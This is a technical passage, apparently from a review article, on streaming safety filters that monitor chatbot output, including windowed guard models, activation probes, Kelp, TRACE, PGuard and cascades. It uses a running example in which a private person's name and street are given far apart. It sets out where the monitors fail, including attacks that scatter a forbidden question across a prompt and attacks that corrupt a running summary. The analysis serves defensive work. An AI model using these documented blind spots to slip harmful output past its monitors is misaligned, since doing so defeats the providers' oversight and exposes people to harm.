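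Streaming adds a difficulty because the end of the response isn't known in advance. The filter could read the second window after the last token, but a user who sees text immediately would have read everything by then. It could instead move the second window forward with the newest text, which would close the gap in the middle and let the filter read any two passages less than 1,536 tokens apart together. But it would have to reread the window after each move, because its cached results already reflect the older tokens. An operator could avoid that work by keeping the original cache and continuing past 2,048 tokens, but would have to test how well the model performs at that length.

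### Checking the prefix after each sentence

SentGuard (June 2026) also uses the whole prefix but gives a verdict only at the end of a sentence. Yu and colleagues define its verdict on the $i$-th sentence as

$$d_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(\text{unsafe} \mid x,\, y_{\le \tau_i}) \ge \eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the position at which the sentence ends and $\eta$ is the threshold. The check on the sentence about Mill Lane therefore includes Marta's name and her hospital, and the display buffer keeps that sentence from the user until the verdict arrives. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious policies too, because HaloGuard 2.0 usually raises its alarm some tokens after the harm begins.

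To train SentGuard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut responses off at the ends of sentences and labelled each prefix as safe, uncertain or unsafe, with its risk level and type of harm. In unsafe responses, they took more prefixes from around the first sentence with unsafe evidence, so that training would include many examples from just before and after the change. An operator can choose to stop a response when the label is "uncertain" or keep monitoring it.

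In an additional experiment, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences. Adding partial conversations to the training data raised this to 88.7%. On StreamSafe, the same change raised the figure from 66.9% to 89.8%. Larger base models made almost no difference on StreamSafe, where versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters all caught between 89.6% and 89.8%.

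The table compares SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in tests by Yu and colleagues. A safe response counts as a false positive if the guard model flags it at any point.

| Test set | SentGuard, caught within two sentences | SentGuard, false positives | Qwen3Guard-Stream, caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
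| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 7.4% | 69.6% | 9.3% |

(The 4.8% is calculated from the published average.) SentGuard has an edge on StreamSafe because it was trained on the same kind of data, but the large difference on WildGuardTest comes from an independent benchmark. The two approaches are much closer on complete responses, where SentGuard averages an F1 of 88.7 and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard-8B averages 88.5. SentGuard's main advantage is therefore that it recognizes unsafe responses early.

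This measure counts only alarms raised in the first two sentences of the response, regardless of where the harm begins. If a response becomes unsafe in its tenth sentence, a classifier gets credit only for an alarm raised long before the violation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard raises its first alarm after an average of 4.7% of the response. By then it has read the prompt and perhaps a sentence or two, so the result provides almost no information about how well it uses a long prefix.

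StreamSafe's format would suit both such a test and training for it, because each label applies to a prefix. A developer could add the four versions of the choir history and label every prefix under the policy. The prefix that ends with the sentence about Mill Lane is unsafe in the forbidden version but safe in the street-only version. A classifier can learn to separate these two examples only by using the name 900 tokens earlier.

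## Probes that read the generating model's own activations

A guard model that keeps the whole prefix repeats computation the generating model has already done. By the time it writes the next word of the choir history, the generating model has processed every earlier token and stored the results in its attention cache. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's activations directly. It needs no cache of its own and processes no text, so a longer lookback doesn't increase the compute or memory it uses.

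### What one token's activations contain

At each token, every layer of the generating model produces a list of numbers called activations. The attention layers draw on all earlier tokens, so the activations at "Mill Lane" can reflect Marta's name 900 tokens earlier, and the user's prompt as well. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h_t$ by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b.$$

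A positive score means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the generating model unchanged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation a probe adds to Gemma 3 27B, assuming the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard model would take about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many, so the probe would still need far less computation if the assumed dimensions were somewhat off.

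In principle, the probe's lookback covers the whole prefix, but the probe can use an earlier fact only if the activations represent it in a form the probe can read. The generating model computes these activations to predict the next token. After "and she lives on", representing who "she" is helps with that prediction, so the activations may well include Marta's name. Representing that the name and the street together identify a private person helps much less.

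A linear probe also can't work out every combination for itself. Suppose a response names one of two singers, Marta or Anna, and later gives the street of one of them. The policy forbids it only if the name and the street belong to the same woman. If the activations represent the name and the street as separate features, Marta's name adds some amount $m$ to the score and Anna's adds $a$, while Marta's street adds $p$ and Anna's adds $q$. The two forbidden combinations have the same total as the two permitted ones:

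$$(m+p)+(a+q) = (m+q)+(a+p).$$

If both forbidden combinations exceed the threshold, at least one permitted combination must exceed it too. Either the generating model must already have matched the street to the name, or the probe needs another layer that can do this.

A linear probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained linear probes for three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using the activations at the last token they kept of each response. Half of the responses were harmful. At the best layer, which was the 14th in one model and the 34th in another, the probes correctly classified 83–86% of the responses to WildGuard prompts. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer, which worked better in their tests than any smaller selection.

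### Combining scores over many tokens

A probe produces a score at every token, and the filter has to turn these scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt. The study covers only prompts, but the same calculations work on responses.

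The simplest method averages the scores of all tokens. A streaming filter needs to store only the running total and the number of tokens. A moving average instead favours recent tokens:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}.$$

The filter stores one number, a running average of the token scores, and uses the highest value so far as its score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting in the study, a score from ten tokens ago contributes less than 0.1% of the current average. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent tokens, and any connection to distant text has to come from the activations.

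An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$. Each of its $H$ heads then has one learned vector $q_h$ that determines the weights and another, $v_h$, that determines the scores:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}}.$$

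The probe doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens as the text grows, because the filter can keep a running numerator and denominator for each head and add each new token's terms to them.

MultiMax, a design from the study, keeps only the highest score for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h^\top y_j).$$

If one head responds to a private person's name and another to a street, their maxima work much like the stored bits that could enforce the rule about Marta. But MultiMax adds the heads' scores, so, like a linear probe, it can't match names to streets by itself.

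A rolling attention probe computes the weighted average only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The window is still fixed, but it moves over activations instead of text, so the probe can connect details 900 tokens apart if the activations at the second detail already reflect the first.

### From short training prompts to long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of these probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made mostly of harmless code. In the long attacks, a harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last block. The multi-turn attacks begin harmlessly or ambiguously and escalate over several turns.

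| Design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
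| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging fails because the request disappears among the code. Attention helps little at this length. Even if a head gives each token of a 100-token request 1,000 times the weight of a filler token, the request receives only 10% of the total weight among 900,000 tokens of code. (The paper says that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but its own table shows the opposite.)

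Taking a maximum prevents this dilution, but it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. MultiMax flags 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flags 82%. Rolling attention is the better compromise because averaging over ten tokens reduces the influence of a single high-scoring one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at versions of MultiMax.

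Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and found that the design mattered far more than the starting point. Switching from the plain average to the best design lowered the weighted error of a typical version from 0.064 to 0.025, while picking the best version of a given design usually lowered it by only about 0.003. The researchers couldn't establish which of the leading designs is best because the margins of error overlap.

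Each long attack contains one concentrated request, so it tests whether a probe can find a local violation in a very long text. Multi-turn attacks come closer to testing whether a probe can detect evidence that builds up. Rolling attention misses about a quarter of them, although its training included conversations of this type. The moving average misses far fewer, but only because it flags nearly everything, including three quarters of the harmless conversations, of which the percentages suggest there are only about 61. Even the multi-turn attacks eventually become explicit, so a probe may be able to recognize the last request without connecting it to earlier turns.

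### Judging the response with its conversation

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic apply probes to a prompt and its complete response together. Their earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that read only the response. A response can look harmless on its own if the prompt gave ordinary words coded meanings. A user can also scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long prompt and ask the model to reassemble them. The researchers therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier that checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the conversation as context.

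In tests where paid attackers sought information about weapons of mass destruction, the earlier system had 13 serious failures in about 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. That is less than half the failure rate, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, one would expect about four failures in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur about a fifth of the time. The evidence is stronger when combined with results from the two later systems that also judge exchanges. All three together had eight failures in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The protected models and the attackers' rewards differed between tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

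Scattered questions are the closest these tests come to dispersed evidence. The researchers expected them to become easier to detect when the model starts reassembling the pieces in its response, because the text then resembles known types of code. In the choir history, however, the user connects three ordinary sentences without the model reassembling them.

A probe doesn't need a special design to judge exchanges, since the generating model has the conversation in context anyway. The difficulty is in training it, because the labels again describe whole exchanges rather than single tokens. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. They then weight each position's error by how harmful the probe considers it:

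$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a safe one, $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

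Suppose a harmful response has 1,000 tokens, the first 900 of which are harmless, and the probe correctly scores those 900 at −4 and the last 100 at 3. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.6, nearly all of it a penalty for scoring the harmless tokens as harmless. With the weighted loss, those 900 tokens together receive 0.8% of the weight, and the loss is 0.08. Now suppose the probe wrongly scores 16 tokens at 3 in a safe response of the same length and scores the rest at −4. Equal weights would give a loss of only 0.07, but the weighted loss is 2.9 because those 16 tokens receive 95% of the weight. Penalizing brief false alarms this heavily suits a filter that stops the response after a single alarm.

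The probe thus learns roughly when harm begins, without anyone marking where it starts. It could in principle learn the rule about Marta from whole-response labels, because her name would appear in both permitted and forbidden examples, and only the street after it would distinguish them.

Smoothing the scores could hide a short violation. Suppose the score is −4 throughout and rises to 6 for the three tokens of a street name. The average over 16 tokens is then −2.1, and the filter misses the violation. For the average to reach zero, the three tokens would need scores above 17, or the activations would have to keep signalling the violation after the street name ends. In use, the probe saves memory by using a moving average instead, which has a similar effect if older scores fade slowly. The researchers expect genuine harm to produce consistent evidence over many tokens. That is reasonable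 for instructions on making a weapon, but less so for a single address that completes a set.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens, from attackers whose work they had not used in training. At a threshold where 0.1% of ordinary conversations were refused, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe on all layers. That nearly matched a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and using both worked best. An alarm at any point counted as a successful defence, even if the user might already have read the harmful part, so the true success rate of the attacks may be higher.

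The complete system, in which the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's original 2025 system refused 0.38%, but the exchange classifier without a probe had already reduced this to 0.038%. The probe's main benefit is therefore that it reduces computation, with the complete system using about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

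### Detectors with a memory of their own

The probes above rely almost entirely on the generating model to retain information from earlier tokens. Three other systems add a small memory that carries over from one token to the next. In principle, this memory can preserve evidence that the generating model no longer represents because the evidence isn't useful for its own processing.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, use a gated memory with 20 million trainable parameters. At each token, the detector computes a candidate $\hat s_t$ for the new memory from the current activations and the old memory $s_{t-1}$. A gate $u_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, then determines how much to replace:

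$$s_t = (1-u_t)\odot s_{t-1} + u_t\odot \hat s_t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. If a gate averages 0.01, almost nothing of Marta's name remains after 900 tokens ($0.99^{900} \approx 0.0001$). If it averages 0.001, about 41% remains. The detector can therefore preserve a detail over that distance only if it has learned to keep the relevant gates nearly closed. Kelp's memory starts from a summary of the prompt, so the detector doesn't have to step through the prompt token by token.

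Kelp also pushes the memory further in the direction of its latest change, supposedly to anticipate rising risk. In use, this extra step is 1/2,048 of the change, which seems too small to matter.

Kelp learns from whole-response labels, as Anthropic's probe does, but uses a different loss. The loss treats the first ten tokens as safe, gives the last ten the response's label, and penalizes frequent changes and decreases in predicted risk in between. Like first-unsafe-token labels, this approach suits the rule about Marta but not the story of the fraudulent doctor.

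Good verdicts during streaming require both the memory and the new loss. On the WildGuard prompts, a simple probe on the newest token reached a streaming F1 of 49.8%. Adding the memory alone gave 50.9%, the new loss alone 41.2%, and both together 83.3%. The memory alone raised F1 at the end of the response from 24.1% to 84.3%, so the loss mainly prevents false alarms before the response ends. In the speed test, Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of the generation time.

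TRACE, Garg and colleagues' detector, uses the same kind of gated memory, with only 64 numbers in five of its six versions and 256 in the other. The memory starts at zero, and TRACE reads only the response's activations, which still reflect the prompt. TRACE also matches each token's activations to the nearest of 800 learned patterns so that people can later inspect what led to an alarm. On Qwen3-8B, a version without these patterns was about as accurate.

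At each token, TRACE estimates a small additional risk $q_i$ and accumulates it:

$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i).$$

This total can't fall, so ten suspicious passages that each contribute 7% bring it to 52%, enough to trigger an alarm at the usual threshold of 50%, even if the passages are hundreds of tokens apart. But a constant error of 0.1% per token also triggers an alarm after about 700 tokens. False alarms accumulate in a windowed filter by the same formula, with windows in place of tokens.

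The results by response length fit this concern. Garg and colleagues set thresholds for TRACE and Kelp that wrongly flagged at most 5% of safe validation responses. They then divided the harmful and safe test responses separately into fifths by length. With three generating models and two sets of prompts, this gives 30 comparisons.

| Measure | TRACE better | Equal | Kelp better |
|---|---|---|---|
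| Unsafe recall | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 11 | 11 | 8 |

On S-Eval, one of the two sets, most of both detectors' false positives were in the longest fifth of the safe responses. WildGuard showed no such consistent pattern. An overall rate can hide this concentration. If 5% of all safe responses trigger an alarm and 60% of those are in the longest fifth, the rate there is 15%, compared with 2.5% for the rest. Kelp's score doesn't accumulate as TRACE's does, but it has the same problem because any alarm in a long response still counts.

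The comparison also depends on whose version of Kelp one uses. Garg and colleagues had to rebuild it, found that Kelp's paper and code disagree on some details, and got lower scores than the original for five of six combinations:

| Streaming F1 | Kelp, as first published | Kelp, as rebuilt | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 83.3% | 80.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 92.5% | 89.6% | 93.5% |
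| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 81.2% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 95.9% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 77.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 90.3% | 90.4% | 91.8% |

TRACE beats the rebuilt Kelp in five of six cases but beats the published Kelp in only four, and three of those four wins are by about one point or less.

### Does the added memory help?

*PGuard* (2026), by the Alibaba group that also developed Kelp, provides the clearest test. It has three variants that read the same layers. The first stores nothing between tokens. The second keeps several moving averages of each layer's activations that decay at different rates, and uses attention to combine them with the current token. The third has a gated memory that, like Kelp's, starts from a summary of the prompt.

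A moving average with an effective length of 100 tokens loses old information about as fast as a Kelp gate that averages 0.01, and one with an effective length of 1,000 tokens about as fast as a gate that averages 0.001. Storing three averages of 4,096 numbers for each of four layers would take 96 KiB per response, less than the guard model in the earlier example stores for a single token.

| Average F1 on eight response benchmarks | No memory | Moving averages | Gated memory |
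|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5% | 83.3% | 86.0% |

Memory improves F1 by three to six and a half points, but it also smooths the scores, so the gain may not come from remembering distant passages. With moving averages, about 93% of the S-Eval samples that PGuard flagged had at least 50 unsafe scores in a row, compared with 60–69% without memory. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text, before a long memory could have made much difference.

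PGuard can save time by reporting a score only once every ten tokens. It still updates its memory at each token, so it doesn't skip any text between reports. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard's variants reduced throughput by 0.8–2.3%. False positives are a bigger obstacle. In a sample of real WildChat conversations that the developers treat as benign, PGuard flagged 4.4–5.4% of responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.9%.

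### Access, retraining and a missing test

A developer who uses a chatbot through an ordinary interface receives the model's text but not its activations, so only the provider or someone running an open model can use these detectors. The provider also has to connect the detector to the software that runs the model, and doing this carelessly can delay many users' responses at once. Much of the work on PGuard goes into avoiding such delays.

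Each model represents text differently, so a provider that changes models has to retrain the detector. Anthropic's researchers used separate probes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and PGuard selects its layers separately for each model. Training can be quick. Kelp needed about an hour for 9,000 labelled responses. Collecting the labels takes longer, but Garg and colleagues found that labelled responses from one model can be reused for another by running them through the new model to get its activations. With reused responses, TRACE's F1 stayed within about 5.5 points of its score with the new model's own responses. Their version of Kelp was less robust and in one case fell from 91.6% to 60.5% on complete responses. Li, Wu and colleagues also saw larger losses between model families than within one.

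None of these five studies tests a response that is harmful only because it combines details that are far apart. The four versions of the choir history could be used for such a test without any new text from the protected model. A researcher could run stored responses through the protected model, as Garg and colleagues did, and collect the activations at the end of the sentence about Mill Lane. At that point, a probe can tell the forbidden version from the street-only version only if the activations reflect the earlier name. The researcher would train the probe on some people and test it on others, so that it can't just learn particular names.

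## Adding memory and full-response checks to a windowed filter

A developer who receives only a chatbot's text can't use a probe, and a guard model that keeps the whole prefix may not fit in memory. The developer can still use a fast windowed filter and add a record of what has already appeared, a check of the full response after the last token, or both.

### A list of details already given

Suppose a developer adds a list of personal details to a filter with NeMo's default windows. An extractor, which can be a small model or a set of rules, reads each window and reports which details it found and whom they describe. The filter adds them to that person's entry and blocks the response once an entry contains a name, a workplace and a street. On the choir history, this works as follows:

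| Check | Tokens the extractor reads | Detail found | Marta's entry after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | her name | name |
| 2 | 151–400 | none | name |
| 3 | 351–600 | the hospital | name, workplace |
| 4 | 551–800 | none | name, workplace |
| 5 | 751–1,000 | Mill Lane | name, workplace, street: block |

The last window contains only the street, Mill Lane, and the other two details come from the list. If the filter releases text only once it passes the check, the user receives 800 tokens but not the street name.

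Check 3 is harder than it looks in the table. Its window starts at token 351 and includes the statement that "she" works at the city hospital, but Marta's name is at token 50. The extractor can link the two only if it also receives the list, or at least the name of the last person mentioned. If the response mentions another singer, Anna, at token 300, an extractor that assumes "she" is the last woman mentioned records the hospital under Anna, and Marta's entry never fills up. Recording the hospital under both women prevents this miss, but if Anna is the one who works there, Marta's entry fills up wrongly and the filter blocks a permitted response.

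The developer can reduce such errors by running a longer check before blocking. When Marta's entry fills up, a guard model reads all 1,000 tokens once, and the filter blocks the response only if the guard model confirms the violation. The extractor can then err toward recording too much, because a wrong entry leads to one extra check instead of a blocked response.

The filter can miss a violation if its memory records too little. If the extractor finds each of three details 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds all three in about 86% of cases ($0.95^3$). Repetition helps, since a name that appears a dozen times gives the extractor a dozen chances to find it.

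### Counters and flags

A counter for copied words has to count words in the overlap between windows only once. Suppose the limit is 90 words and an essay quotes four passages of 20 words each. The total of 80 is permitted. But if two of the passages lie in the 50 tokens that the filter reads twice, a simple counter counts them twice, reaches 120, and blocks the essay.

Counting only the new tokens in each window causes the opposite error, an undercount. If a chunk ends six words into a 20-word quotation, the filter may not recognize those six words as copied. The next window contains the whole quotation, but the filter counts only the 14 new words. Storing the position of the last word counted fixes this. The second check then adds all 20 words if the first check counted none, and 14 if it counted six.

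A developer who builds a counter on a commercial filter also needs these positions. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which describes the Azure OpenAI service, warns that several of the filter's reports can refer to the same tokens. In one sample stream, the first report covers characters 44 to 198 and a later one covers characters 44 to 571. Adding their lengths gives 681 characters, though the two reports together cover only 527, because the overlap is counted twice.

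According to Microsoft, the service can also report severity levels for content it is configured not to block. An application could count how many stretches of a response the service grades as "low" for violence, and request a longer check after the fifth. This wouldn't help in Marta's case, because the service would grade every window about her as "safe".

To check for a required statement, the filter compares its two flags when the response ends, one for medical advice and one for the recommendation to see a doctor. It should also record why the response ended. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* distinguishes a response that the model finished from one that reached a length limit. A response that reached the limit may lack the recommendation only because the model ran out of room.

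### Passing a summary from window to window

Lists, counters and flags work only for evidence that the developer thought of in advance. A running summary is more flexible. At each check, a language model reads the summary so far and the newest window, gives a verdict, and writes an updated summary for the next check. If $S_i$ is the summary after check $i$ and $w_i$ is the window, then

$$S_i = g(S_{i-1}, w_i),$$

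where $g$ is the model that writes the summary. The summary could record that a speech belongs to a swindler in a short story, or that a response has already given two hints about a confidential instruction. A developer would struggle to define a separate flag for every such case.

*HaloGuard 1.0* rejects hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each section of a text and then summarizes the summaries, because it adds a component that can "drop safety-critical detail". The same objection applies to running summaries. After the first window of the choir history, a sensible summary might mention the choir's founding and the introduction of several singers but omit Marta's name, because nothing yet indicates that it will matter 900 tokens later.

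The risk of losing a detail grows with each update. Suppose each detail has an independent 95% chance of being kept at each update. Marta's name goes through four updates before check 5 and the hospital goes through two, so both are still there in about 74% of cases ($0.95^6$). In a 4,000-token response with the name in the first chunk and the street in the last, the name alone goes through 19 updates and is still there in only about 38% of cases. Real summaries may do better, because a model that has kept a detail once is likely to copy it again.

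Hierarchical summarization loses less detail over long stretches of text. With 20 sections in groups of five, a detail goes through three rounds of summarizing instead of up to 19, and survives in 86% of cases under the same assumption. But it needs complete sections, so it suits a finished text better than a stream.

The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to prefer the independent sliding windows that HaloGuard 1.0 uses, because they are certain to lose Marta's name, while a summary only may. Independent windows are more reliable for catching a harmful passage that fits into one of them, since the classifier reads the original words. A developer can get both advantages by giving the classifier the summary followed by the newest window, word for word.

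The content of the summary depends heavily on the instructions for writing it. If the developer tells the model to record every private person and everything the response says about them, the summary will be close to the list above, but in prose. A user can also try to corrupt the summary, for instance by asking the chatbot to end each section with a note that all the people in it are fictional.

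*HaloGuard 1.0* raises this objection but does not test how often summaries lose the decisive detail. This would be fairly easy to measure, because a summary is readable text. A tester could run the four versions of the choir history through the filter and look for Marta's name in the summary after each check. The test would also show whether an error occurred because the summary lost the name or because the classifier received the name but failed to use it.

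Writing a summary also takes longer than giving a verdict. At 9.5 milliseconds per token, a typical speed for a model with 8 billion parameters, a 100-token summary takes about a second. A 200-token chunk takes four seconds to generate, so the filter has enough time if it gives its verdict first and writes the summary while the next chunk accumulates.

### What a check at the end can establish

A full-response check needs no such memory because the classifier reads the complete text in one pass. It can detect a missing disclaimer, a one-sided answer, or a contradiction between distant passages. It also has access to explanations that come late in the response, such as the one revealing that the doctor is a swindler.

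Dilution can still make it miss a short harmful passage in a long response, so the window checks remain useful for local violations.

A delayed check is a full-response check only if it judges the whole response together. HaloGuard 1.0's asynchronous pass covers the entire prompt after an inline check has read a single window, but it judges each window separately. If Astroware AI ran the same kind of pass on the choir history an hour after the response ended, the pass would still not connect Marta with Mill Lane.

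Turning off streaming doesn't guarantee a full-response check. According to Microsoft, a request without streaming normally returns no text if the filter flags the response, but in rare cases it can return part of a longer response. The documentation doesn't explain why, or say whether the classifiers process long responses in one pass.

An operator also has to confirm that the check ran. If Microsoft's filter is down or doesn't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the application can detect this only by checking the results for an error message. An application that accepts any response that wasn't flagged would accept every response during such a failure.

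### Microsoft's two streaming modes

By default, Microsoft collects part of the response in a buffer, runs the filter on it, then either releases the text or returns an error, and repeats this until the response ends. Microsoft describes the released content as "fully vetted", but the page does not give the size of the buffer or the amount of earlier text the filter reads with it. According to this description, every piece passes a check before the user sees it, but it is unclear whether any check would connect Marta's name with her street.

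In 2024, Microsoft offered the asynchronous mode, which filters in the background, only as a preview for customers with special approval. It is now generally available, though changing the setting requires permission to modify the filter's policies. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

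Microsoft guarantees the asynchronous filter's signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. In English this is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds at 50 tokens per second. The guarantee limits the delay after the filter finds a violation but doesn't cover how far back the filter reads. A filter with a lookback of 50 tokens could meet the guarantee for every violation it detects and still miss the choir history. A missing disclaimer has no location in the text, so it is also unclear where the 1,000 characters would begin.

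The filter's last report can arrive after the message that the model has stopped, as it does in Microsoft's sample of a harmless response. An application that closes the connection at that message would never receive the verdict on the end of the response, where a violation like Marta's would be complete.

### After the user has received the text

If a late check finds a violation, the application can remove the response from the screen. Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to add this feature. Removal is useful because models generate text faster than people read it. A response of 1,000 tokens has about 750 words and takes 20 seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second. Someone who reads 240 words per minute has read about 80 words by then and would need almost three minutes to reach Mill Lane. If a full-response check takes less than a second, the application can remove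 the response long before that.

Removal protects a user who reads from the beginning and wasn't looking for the address. A user who wants it can scroll to the end, take a screenshot or receive the stream through a program that saves every token. Removal also helps little when the harm is in the first sentence.

Replacement is better when most of the response is acceptable. The application could remove the street from the choir history, check the new version, and then show it. But a user who has kept the first version can compare the two and see which detail the provider wanted to hide. Removing the whole paragraph about Marta may be safer.

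Other measures apply to later responses. A human reviewer can decide unclear cases, and those decisions can serve as test data for the filter. Providers can also restrict an account. Microsoft says it monitors for signs of use that violates its terms, separately from the content filter. Restricting an account makes sense if a user repeatedly tries to identify private people. It would be unfair in the choir example, because the user asked for a history and the model added Marta's address without being asked.

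Late detection can also have legal consequences. Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims under its Customer Copyright Commitment, but it warns that text flagged as protected material only after being sent might not qualify. For a publisher using the service, this could be a stronger reason to choose the default mode than the few seconds of exposure.

### Sending suspicious responses to a stronger classifier

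Carefully checking every full response with a large model may be too expensive. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a better one. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system before they added probes. They based the second stage on Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a language model about a third of its size and cost for the first. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A false alarm in the first stage only adds computation, since the second stage makes the decision.

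The system used less than a fifth of the computation of the earlier exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier alone reduced computation to a third, and adding the first stage reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage has to read everything and accounts for about 77% of the remaining computation. Replacing it with a probe later cut the total by another factor of eight. In that version, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

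Attackers found five serious failures in about 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they don't suggest that the first stage missed many successful attacks. No attack from the main test program got answers to all the target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts outside that program did find such attacks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

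*PGuard* describes a similar arrangement, in which a token-level detector checks all traffic and passes flagged content to a separate guard model that reasons about each case. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that its small model could send prompts it can't classify confidently to its larger one. In all three designs, a response that the first stage classifies as clearly safe never reaches the second.

### How the first stage limits recall

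Let $r_1$ be the share of violations that the first stage forwards and $r_2$ the share of those that the second stage catches. The recall of the cascade is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2.$$

If the first stage forwards 40% of whole-response violations and the second stage catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 36%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 40%. Doubling the share that the first stage forwards would raise it to 72%.

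The table compares this cascade with two simpler schemes. It assumes that 100 of 100,000 responses contain a whole-response violation and that the full-response check in each scheme catches 90% of the violations it reads.

| Responses that receive a full-response check | Number of checks | Violations among them | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 90 |
| The 10% that the first stage forwards | 10,000 | 40 | 36 |
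| A random 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 9 |

For the same number of checks, the cascade catches four times as many violations as a random sample. This advantage disappears if the first stage scores violating responses no higher than ordinary ones. For example, a short-window classifier that gives every window of the choir history a low score would forward such responses no more often than ordinary ones, and the cascade would catch about nine violations, the same as the random sample.

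Operators therefore can't assume that Cunningham and colleagues' first stage would forward as high a share of attacks under other policies. The threshold reflects attacks on rules about weapons, and the classifier reads the conversation along with the response. An operator who adds a rule about private people has to measure $r_1$ again using violations of that rule.

A better first stage for Marta's case would look for parts of a violation. For example, it could forward every response that names a private person. That rule would be too strict for blocking responses, but using it to forward them only causes some unnecessary checks, and it catches every violation in which the extractor finds the name. The operator can also forward all responses above a certain length, because a response that fits into one window doesn't need a second check for distant evidence.

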